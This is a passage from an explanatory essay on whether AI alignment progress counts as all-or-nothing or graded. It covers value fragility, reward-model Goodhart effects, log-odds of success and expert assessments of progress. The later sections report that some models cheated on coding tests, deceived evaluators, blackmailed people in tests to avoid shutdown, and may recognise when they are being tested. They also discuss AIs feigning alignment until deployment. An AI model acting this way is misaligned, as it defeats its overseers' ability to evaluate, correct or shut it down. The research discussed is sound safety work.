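| 50% chance | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90% chance | 0.5 | 4.5 |

If alignment requires all three agendas, the funder should back the weakest. This is a numerical version of Wentworth's advice about bottlenecks. If any one agenda is enough, the funder should back the strongest. Neither rule depends on whether partial success within an agenda counts. Two people who hold the binary view of every agenda can still disagree about which to fund if they disagree about whether all three are needed or one is enough. Shared assumptions among researchers would change the figures in both cases.

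### How published models encode success

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI in a diagram that can take probabilities as inputs. At the top level of the project's preliminary model of safety research, any one of three routes is enough to avoid a misaligned advanced AI: nobody builds it, people correct its faults as they go, or they align it in advance. Within a single research agenda, success can require several conditions together.

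One of the agendas in the model is iterated distillation and amplification, in which people work with copies of an AI to train a more capable successor, then repeat the process. The agenda counts as successful only if it is ready in time, is affordable to train, is competitive when it runs, works at any level of capability, and has a training objective whose best solutions are aligned. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of being met, the agenda would have a 17% chance of success. Raising one condition's chance to 80% would add 2.4 percentage points. An agenda that met only four conditions would get no credit. The modellers recognised this as a weakness, but found it hard to reason about degrees of success. They asked researchers to explain what their agendas would contribute if they fell short.

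The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, commissioned models that compare programmes for students and professionals using a graded measure, quality-adjusted research years. This measure weights each year of research by the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of the topic. Twice as many of these years count as twice as much. A $110,000 workshop at a machine learning conference produced an expected 360 of these years. The Center acknowledges that its models ignore threshold effects and interactions between programmes.

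Giving linear credit makes little difference for a programme of this size if the difficulty is very uncertain. In the earlier example, after 1,000 unsuccessful researcher-years, another 360 would add 6.7 percentage points to the chance of success. Linear credit, which multiplies the value of the next researcher-year by 360, gives 7.8 points. But if success is certain to need at least another 1,000 researcher-years, the workshop achieves nothing unless others continue the work.

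The Center's assumption about timing has a larger effect. It treats research as losing 20% of its value for each year of delay, because early researchers can help a new subfield to grow. A year of research today is therefore worth six years of research done eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a doctorate. For someone who thinks that research gains 20% in value each year, perhaps because useful work requires more advanced models, a year today is worth only 0.23 years done eight years from now. The estimated value of training that student differs by a factor of about 26 between the two assumptions. On a pure threshold view, a year of research counts the same whenever it happens before the deadline.

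The estimate of 49 microdooms for an extra career assumes that 350 people work in the field, that 100,000 would be ideal, that reaching this number would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. Cotton-Barratt's model gives the same curve for a problem that might need anywhere from 1 to 100,000 people. The table keeps the 20-point reduction and changes the other assumptions. All entries are in microdooms.

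| Assumption | 351st person | 1,001st person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic benefit, as in the original | 49 | 17 |
| All or nothing, needs 1 to 100,000 people, no success so far | 101 | 43 |
| Equal benefit from each of the 100,000 people | 2 | 2 |
| All or nothing, needs 1,000 to 10,000 people | 0 | 87 |

The binary view doubles the original estimate when nobody knows the difficulty, because none of the benefit has been gained yet. In the last row, the 351st person adds nothing alone but could still be valuable by helping the field reach 1,000. The simplest graded view gives by far the lowest figure above zero, because it spreads the benefit evenly over a workforce nearly 300 times the current one. Published estimates can therefore differ because of the shape of the curve, so it helps to check that before concluding that researchers disagree about the risk.

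*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) presents a more recent graded model, which assumes that each doubling of the field's total research reduces the risk by 5% of its current level. Its author took the 5% figure from an online comment and considers it the least certain in the model. With that figure, a new researcher's work is worth about as much as donating $5 million a year to highly effective global health charities.

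In May 2026 the author reported errors in the model's inputs. The model used a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe, which the author had attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but the group's actual 2022 estimate was 25%. The estimated benefit is proportional to this probability, so this correction alone would make the benefit about 33 times as large. The author left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

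A commenter objected that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research could do harm, for example by making AI easier to commercialise. The author suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected reduction of 8%. Another commenter pointed to a calculator from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which by default gives a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If the project does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. If good and bad effects were equally large, the expected harm would cancel three sevenths of the expected benefit.

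## Whether a partly aligned AI gives a partly good outcome

Any estimate of the value of alignment research must include a figure for how good the outcome would be if an AI were only partly aligned. A partly aligned superintelligence could still cause a disaster, even though an unfinished alignment theory can help later researchers.

"Partly aligned" can describe several kinds of error. An AI may care about everything people care about but give some of it the wrong weight, it may leave something out, or it may behave well only while doing so serves its own goals. These errors have very different consequences, and people who disagree about partial alignment often have different errors in mind.

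### The claim that value is fragile

In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument that a small error can be ruinous. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy most but does not care what they are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

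He concludes that human value has more than one component whose loss would leave the future almost worthless, though he does not claim this about every component. He would welcome a future civilisation even if he could not understand its pleasures. But he worries that most possible minds would lack boredom, which he considers a quirk of human evolution, and would explore just long enough to find a good option and then repeat it. Elsewhere he compares the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone 90% similar to the right person.

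In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still do not expect "mostly aligned" AIs to give mostly okay outcomes. They say that alignment doesn't have to be perfect for an excellent long-term outcome, and that people who know what they are doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they argue that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good future, just as an embezzler can handle most of a company's money honestly while stealing some of it.

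This is a threshold view with a very high bar. It depends partly on their doubt that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. It doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent overnight, since the book's story of a catastrophe involves AIs not far beyond human ability.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned a version of the fragility claim into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a fixed goal, or proxy, that covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. The robot keeps optimizing the proxy for as long as it can.

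The theorem says that the person's utility ends up below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least *u* is compact, so no attribute can grow or shrink forever within it.
- An omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

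The first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of resources spent on it buys less utility, with the gain eventually approaching zero. (The theorem's sufficient case also requires that utilities and costs add up separately across attributes, and that raising an attribute never becomes almost free.)

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all states with a utility of at least *u*. From there, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score. So the state with the highest score overall, which the robot is moving towards, must have a utility below *u*. This argument doesn't depend on how many attributes the proxy includes. In the limit, a proxy that covers 99 out of 100 attributes can do as badly as one that covers a single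 attribute, which is the binary view applied to outcomes.

An example shows how omitting an attribute differs from giving it the wrong weight. Suppose people have 10 units of resources to divide between *a* and *b*, and their true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*. To match the theorem, treat ln *a* and ln *b* as the attributes, each of which falls without limit as its argument approaches zero. An AI maximises the same formula, but with a different weight on ln *b*.

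| Weight on *b*, relative to the correct weight | *a* | *b* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| 10% | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| 1% | 9.90 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 0 | approaches 10 | approaches 0 | falls without limit |

Giving *b* half its proper weight lowers the value of the outcome by only 0.12. At 1% of the proper weight, people are about as badly off as if they had one unit of each good, with the other eight thrown away. An AI that omits *b* will pass through the same states and then reach a worse one. Moderate errors in the weights therefore support the graded view, while omissions support the binary view.

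### When an omission does less damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but which optimises only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then falls below where it started.

In this example, limited resources mean that the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best outcome gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, fully optimising only the other two gives each of them 7.07, for a total of 14.1. Omitting diversity and well-being therefore lowers the total by 29%, which is a serious loss but not a catastrophe.

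A good left out of a list of values can also survive as a by-product. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* noted that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. The commenter also thought that people value autonomy mainly for what it helps them do. If so, leaving autonomy out of a list of ultimate values would make no difference.

The outcome also depends on how far the AI optimises. In the logarithm example, an AI that cares only about *a* but stops at *a* = 8 leaves people with a utility of 2.77, which is more than they would get if it gave *b* a tenth of its proper weight and optimised fully. Complete alignment may therefore be unnecessary, and Carlsmith does not require it. An AI with slightly wrong values could still be safe if nothing pushes the world to the extremes that full optimisation would.

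Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do without a full list of those attributes. The other is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most to them in the current state.

Regular updates to a robot's goal guarantee improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If people can't assume that it won't waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also not interfere with people's ability to change its goal. An incomplete goal is therefore much less dangerous in an AI that is corrigible in Christiano's sense, and corrigibility may matter more than further improving the goal.

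### A small weight in the wrong place

Some small errors do more harm than the logarithm example suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must reach an intermediate goal before it can reach its real one. The agent's reward is correct except that it also gives a little credit for the intermediate goal.

Suppose an agent gets 1,000 points for reaching the real goal, but then spends about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again. Pursuing the goal therefore earns about 1 point per step on average. If a faulty reward also gives 50 points for each step at an intermediate goal, the agent earns the most by staying there forever, even though 50 is only a twentieth of 1,000.

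The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. Giving *b* half its proper weight did little harm because the returns to *a* diminish, so the AI still had a reason to provide some *b*. But the returns to the intermediate goal never diminish, and the agent can collect them indefinitely.

Extra goals are not always so harmful. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises the sum of human values and a small, bounded goal unrelated to them. It argues that the resulting world would be good as long as the most the unrelated goal can add is small on the scale of human values. In the logarithm example, if that goal could add at most 0.1, the AI would give up at most 0.1 of true utility for it, and people would keep at least 3.12 of the possible 3.22.

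Even an unbounded extra goal can leave people well off if resources are plentiful. Suppose an AI maximises ln *a* + ln *b* + 0.1*c*, where *c* is worthless to people, and has 1,000 units of resources. It puts 10 units into *a*, 10 into *b* and 980 into *c*. People get twice as much of each good as in the best division of 10 units, which gives 5 of each, but 98% of the resources are wasted.

### Flawed rewards and heavy tails

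Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Its predictions contain errors, so developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) investigates whether this penalty is enough to ensure a good result. It treats each predicted rating as the answer's true quality plus an error.

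If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, on average half of any score comes from quality. An answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected quality of 10. Pushing for higher scores keeps improving the answers, as the graded view would predict.

A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth, occasionally produces values far larger than the rest. If the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score is much more likely to come from one enormous error than from exceptional quality. As the score required for selection rises, the average quality of the selected answers therefore approaches that of unselected ones. Halving every error leaves the tail heavy, so it doesn't improve the result in the limit, which supports the binary view.

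The penalty for drifting does not prevent this. A model could answer as before almost all the time but give an answer that scores 10 million once in a million times. This would raise its average reward by about 10 while barely changing its behaviour. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, since in their theorem the model ends up no better than it started, which need not be a disaster.

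To see which case applies in practice, the team tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, but the team could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Future rewards may also come from sources with heavier tails, such as a trading agent's profits. Developers could cap such rewards, but the agent would then have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

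Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. Even if its errors average zero at every level of quality, the very highest scores will go mostly to middling answers. Other researchers had earlier found in experiments that optimising a reward model too much lowered true quality, and this kind of dependence could explain why.

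### How close is close enough?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Grace (2022) objects that Yudkowsky's examples show only what happens when a component of value goes to zero. She finds "fragile" an odd word for this. Faces would be fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She thinks someone listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. An AI that learns from many examples should make smaller errors, like the wrong weights in the logarithm example.

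One weakness of the analogy is that a face generator produces typical faces, while a powerful AI would look for the world that scores highest by its own values. If we searched for the image that a model rates as most face-like, we might get something that doesn't look like a face.

Training on examples can also produce omissions when two things almost always occur together. In nearly all the examples an AI could learn from, people who feel they have helped a friend really have helped one. Those examples cannot teach the AI whether people value the help or only the feeling, and Yudkowsky's second mind has learned the wrong one. ARC found the same difficulty with its reporter. Data reduces this error only if it includes cases where one occurs without the other.

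Grace's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, because people differ in their values and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Letting an AI with values in that region decide the future would be no worse, in expectation, than letting another person decide it. Incentives can also keep an AI in check if its values fall outside that region but within a larger one, as they do for most people with bad intentions, although she expects this larger region to be smaller for more capable agents.

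Showing that alignment will be imperfect is therefore not enough to show that it will end in catastrophe. The difference between the AI's values and ours would have to be large enough to cause one, and nobody knows how large that is. This is a threshold view, but its bar for success may be lower than the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Grace allows an important exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its developers' goals. Its real values could be almost anything, so more training examples would not bring them closer to ours.

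She also doubts that useful AI systems will pursue their goals to the extreme. If maximising a slightly wrong goal leads to terrible results, customers will have a reason to prefer systems that maximise less, much as employers often prefer people who follow the rules over people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. A system could tidy a house using a huge collection of reflexes, without looking for new ways to tidy it. But commercial pressure would favour only as much caution as customers want, and some of the harm may fall on other people. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) disputed her case point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*.

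### How much of the best future a good future contains

A future that most people would call wonderful may still be worth only a small fraction of the best one possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly great" if it has at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, and "near-best" if it has at least 90%. They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles, and set the value of near-term extinction at zero. For example, if an even chance of a near-best future or near-term extinction is better than a guaranteed alternative, that alternative is worth less than half as much as the near-best future.

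*No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they choose, in a world with no war and little suffering. This society could still lose most of its potential value through a single flaw. It might be too small, if a flourishing galaxy is billions of times better than a flourishing solar system. It might treat conscious software as property, or fill the world with pleasure when friendship and knowledge are what matter.

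Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest modelling the value of the future as a product of many factors. With ten factors, a score of 90% on each gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the best possible value. A future with nine perfect scores and one of 10% has an average score of 91% but only 10% of the best possible value. The second example supports Yudkowsky's claim that one missing component can ruin an otherwise good set of values. The first suggests that small errors in many components can also cause a large loss.

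Partial alignment looks less bleak when compared with a future in which people stay in charge, because people also make moral mistakes and could lose value in the same way. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, expects that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. Suppose a future run by people would achieve 10% of the best feasible value, and one run by a partly aligned AI would achieve 5%. The AI-run future would then fall 95 points short of the best feasible one, but only 5 points short of the one run by people.

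A small fraction of an enormous value can also be large. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or neutral, because our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that. *Value is Fragile*, by contrast, describes the future after a fatal error as one whose loss nobody would mourn.

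The value of partial alignment therefore depends partly on ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, because it means preferring a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who would refuse even a 90–10 gamble considers those futures at least roughly 90% as good as the near-best one. For that person, aligning an AI well enough to leave people alive, free and happy achieves most of the possible benefit.

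### Near misses

Some people whose main concern is preventing suffering worry that a nearly aligned AI could be worse than one that is not aligned at all. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create conscious minds, but one that has learned most human values might create enormous numbers of them, and their lives could be terrible if it has misunderstood suffering. A mistake that reversed the sign of one value would be especially dangerous in an AI that had learned everything else accurately, because the AI could aim precisely for what people want to avoid.

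Yudkowsky's examples end with a future worth about nothing. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's framework, however, a future can have negative value, and on some moral views this doesn't require misery. Critical-level views count a life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some positive level. On such a view, a future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings might be worse than an empty one.

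If near misses are bad enough, the value of the outcome falls before it rises as alignment improves. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future is worth 100, and an AI that is indifferent to people also leaves a future worth 0. A nearly aligned AI leaves a future worth 50 if things go well and −100 if it is a harmful near miss. The nearly aligned AI is then better on average than the indifferent one only if the chance of a harmful near miss is below one in three. If a harmful near miss is worth −1,000, the chance has to be below about 5%.

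Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. The argument also applies only to errors that cause suffering, and most wrong weights and omissions would not cause any. The argument is strongest for methods that try to give an AI a detailed picture of human values and then let it act on that picture without further correction. An AI that does narrow tasks and lets people switch it off could also go wrong, but it would have less reason to fill the future with minds, and people would have a better chance of stopping it.

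## How far along the field is and what a small gain is worth

People who agree about how bad a nearly aligned AI would be can still disagree about the value of a small research advance. A small advance hardly changes the chance of a good outcome if success is very unlikely, but the same advance can change it a lot if the chance is about even.

### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky described this effect in 2017 in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a drone start-up whose project head does not take security seriously. She asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that tips might improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against, but the chance would still round to 0.0%. If the project had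 started at 15%, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds *L* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)), which is the S-shaped logistic curve. In this model each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to *L* and so multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

Differentiating the log-odds, *L* = ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), gives d*L*/d*p* = 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*) = 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so d*p*/d*L* = *p*(1 − *p*). A small gain in log-odds therefore raises the probability most when *p* is 50%, where the rate is 0.25 per unit of log-odds, and the effect shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

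The table shows the effect of a fivefold improvement in the odds from different starting points. The last column uses the assumption from earlier examples that success would remove 5 percentage points of risk.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Points of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Five in a million | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 | 0.19 |
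| 15% | 47% | 32 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 | 0.4 |

Someone who holds the graded view can therefore value a small gain much as someone who holds the binary view does. A fivefold improvement is a large advance, but in the first row it is worth only 0.2 microdooms.

The resemblance ends if many such improvements are coming. Starting from one in a million, six fivefold improvements in the odds raise the chance to 1.5%, and four more raise it to 91%. The last four account for most of the increase, but they would achieve little without the first six, and the order makes no difference to the result. So the value of a contribution depends more on where the field will end up than on where it is now.

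Christiano described a model in which effort multiplies the odds of success. In this model, alignment research has to reach a certain quality *T*, and our uncertainty about the quality it will reach follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. If the expected quality is *m* and the spread is *s*, the log-odds of success are (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Each unit of expected quality then adds 1/*s* to the log-odds, wherever the threshold is. The threshold view, combined with uncertainty about how far the field will get, can therefore produce the logistic curve.

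The exact result depends on the shape of the tails. In the earlier example, which used a bell curve for a field that expected to solve about 50% of the problem, one extra step multiplies the odds of success by 1.17 if the bar is at 50% and by 1.5 if it is at 90%. The gain in log-odds is larger when the bar is far away, but the gain in probability is still tiny.

### Counting progress in log-odds

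On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity's survival. He thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would still leave it near 0%, which makes it hard to stay motivated. He suggested that people instead try to help humanity "die with dignity", with dignity measured in log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a very small chance of survival adds about one bit of dignity, however small the chance was.

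Despite its name, the proposal did not advise giving up, because the only way to earn dignity is to make survival more likely. A colleague at MIRI took the 0% to mean a chance so low that the field could make a lot of progress and still not reach 10%, rather than literally zero. He said that one in a billion would be far too pessimistic. Some readers wondered whether the proposal was an April Fool's joke, but according to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky had said most of the same things on other days.

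A finer unit is useful when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%. A good plan and a poor one look the same when their chances are rounded to the nearest percentage point, but people may still be able to tell that one is worth four units and the other three. This works only if they can judge such improvements better than they can judge the chance of survival itself.

Log-odds can also help people with different overall estimates of the risk agree about a result. Someone who learns one digit of a combination lock has made log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of progress, whether the lock has three dials or ten. Christiano, who disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit, imagined a major theoretical breakthrough that might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The drop is ten percentage points for Christiano and one for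 Yudkowsky, but in log-odds it is 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits, so the two would nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helps.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts log-odds as the goal but calls talk of dying demotivating. Its alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which draws could still win and plans for those. Several commenters worried about this advice. A Magic player can often work out which cards would help, but nobody has such a list for alignment, and people who believe they have found the only way to win may talk themselves into something reckless.

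### Should pessimists plan for being wrong?

Maximising log-odds can conflict with maximising the chance of survival. One commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance with a 50/50 gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance overall, but its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would turn it down and might even avoid finding out how bad the situation is.

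Another commenter pointed out that expected value favours work that pays off if the pessimist is mistaken. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of a view on which the chance of success is one in 100,000, and 10% sure of a view on which it is 30%. Project A multiplies the odds of success by five, but only if the pessimistic view is right. Project B raises the odds by 10%, but only if the hopeful view is right. A adds 0.0036 percentage points to the overall chance of success and B adds about 0.2, so B is almost 60 times as valuable. A's average gain in log-odds, however, is about 150 times B's.

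The reply was that probability is what counts in the long run, but log-odds are a good guide in the short run, much as a gambler does well to stake only a fraction of their money on each bet. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling the gambler's money and a 49% chance of losing it all has a positive expected return, but someone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. Similarly, people far down the curve should collect improvements that build on each other, if they expect more of these and no single large jump.

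This explains why a field might prefer steady gains to a desperate gamble, but it does not settle the choice between A and B, since both are steady gains. Yudkowsky's post contains a better answer. He accepts that his picture could be wrong in a good way, but thinks that any particular surprise people hope for is much less likely. Someone whose plan needs three independent surprises, each with a 10% chance, is planning for one case in a thousand. That is a good reason not to make several convenient assumptions at once. The argument is weaker against a researcher who makes only one, especially if many well-informed people believe it, and for that researcher B is still the better project.

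### Karnofsky's case for a better starting point

In 2023 Karnofsky argued that we are past the bottom of the curve, with a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. At 10%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, over a third of its maximum, so small improvements already have considerable value. If the chance were one in 100,000, the same improvements would be worth about 9,000 times less.

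Karnofsky's hopes rest on AI systems with roughly human abilities, which he thought might be easy to align. Fairly simple measures could be enough, such as training some AIs to find faults in others or searching hard for situations where a model misbehaves. If safe systems then greatly outnumbered unsafe ones, they could do alignment research, produce evidence of danger that persuades governments to act, or find and fix security holes.

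He considered three objections: AI might advance too quickly from human level to far beyond it, even human-level ability might bring dangerous goals, and a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He found all three plausible but gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. If they were independent and each had exactly a 50% chance, there would be a 12.5% chance that none was right. He admitted that his picture was vague and that many people would call it wishful. He compared society's precautions to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

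One of the conditions Karnofsky named has become less favourable. The best models in early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results. He found this reassuring but guessed that it would change. Reinforcement learning is now a much larger part of training, so the record of newer models is a partial test of his optimism.

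### Signs of progress in 2025

Leike was worried about that record in early 2025. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the first models with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and deceived evaluators, and that most would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. A year later he was more optimistic, mainly because of automated audits, in which one AI tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in these audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, improved on that. He rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as about equal to Opus 4.5.

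The models might only have become better at recognising tests. Leike argues against this by noting that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and that the final model was both much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. But Anthropic's audits missed the severe misalignment behind the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, which weakens the case for relying on those audits.

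Leike also thinks that an AI able to do alignment research at a human level is close. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, and models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the team's interview on research ideas. His team had much less success with hard tasks that have no clear right answer, despite spending much of 2025 on them. He hopes to work around this partly by having models repeat the most interesting experiments. One reader objected that every step of research involves judgement, including choosing which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so copies of one model could make the same subtle mistakes throughout.

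### Which dangers has the field met so far?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger accepts much of the same evidence but thinks it concerns the easy part of the problem. At the start of 2024, he listed three ways training might produce a misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. The table compares those estimates with his assessment in November 2025.

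| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Assessment in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen only in its easy form |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly seen yet |

The good news so far has therefore lowered only the smallest of the three estimates. Hubinger calls the second danger easy for now because misaligned models tend to write out their bad intentions, and researchers can provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide it better.

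The third danger worries him most. Training an AI to run a company profitably for years would reward it for gathering resources and power. An AI that developed its own long-term goals during this training would have a reason to behave well until deployment, so training based only on results would not change those goals.

A critic of Hubinger replied that we do have evidence about the hard part. Before 2020, many pessimists expected advanced AI to be a ruthless optimiser, but the systems companies built behave more like people. This is a fair point against a confident prediction of doom, but it is weaker against Hubinger, who worries that long-term training will make future systems less like people than today's.

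### Steam engines, Apollo and "10% done"

Hubinger uses a five-level scale of difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP and impossible. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, Hubinger places alignment no higher than the steam engine and expects the field to succeed. He sees little evidence yet to rule out the Apollo level.

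Even the easier level is not very comforting, because steam engines exploded and killed people for a long time before engineers made them reasonably safe.

The 2026 guess that alignment research is about 10–20% done uses the same scale. Its author used AI chatbots to estimate how much work each project took. The estimates are very rough, as the range for AI safety shows.

| Project | Person-years of work |
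|---|---|
| AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 |
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| P versus NP, from the start to a future solution | 6,000–60,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |

The author then asked how far the earlier projects had come after a similar amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had improved safety valves and knew two of the laws of thermodynamics. Rocketry reached that figure around 1945, when the most advanced rockets were German missiles with a range of 200 miles. The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was at that point and a little more advanced than rocketry was, so it is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo.

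One commenter objected that a year of research achieves more now than it did in the nineteenth century. The author replied that the guess is based mostly on the last five years of progress, so it already accounts for this.

A field that is 10–20% done needs 2.3 to 3.3 doublings of its total work to finish. If the total doubles every three years, that takes seven to ten years, and doubling the growth rate would halve the time. The author does not expect the field to finish before superintelligence at its current pace, and wants to more than double its growth rate and, if possible, gain more time. Knowing that the field is 10% done is therefore little help in estimating its chance of success without a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

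### Less to gain near the top

Further work can also be worth less if success is already likely, because the logistic curve flattens at the top. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, partly because models pick up an understanding of human values from human writing. He also expects progress to remain smooth enough that no single new model gives its owner a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from their failures.

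Dalrymple now puts the risk of extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, if there is no further progress on alignment. If extinction is the only failure that counts, a small improvement in the odds is worth roughly a fifth to a third of what it was on his earlier estimate. Even starting from a 5% risk, a fivefold improvement in the odds would still remove about 4 percentage points, or 40,000 microdooms.

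Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for supervising more capable AIs had worked better than he expected, though he thinks many things will start to fail once models are far beyond human ability. He believes the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. This would put the world somewhere on the steep middle part of the logistic curve, where small gains are worth the most.

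## Whether partial progress can be measured and will last

If small gains are worth the most in the middle of the logistic curve, people need a way to detect them. The graded view needs a scale whose intermediate scores are meaningful, and the threshold view needs tests that can show a low failure rate. Both views also depend on gains carrying over from one model to the next, because developers often replace models within months.

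### The share of a gap recovered

One graded measure comes from experiments in which a weak AI model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined the measure, called performance gap recovered (PGR), using three scores:

- Weak performance: the score of a small model that researchers train on correct answers.
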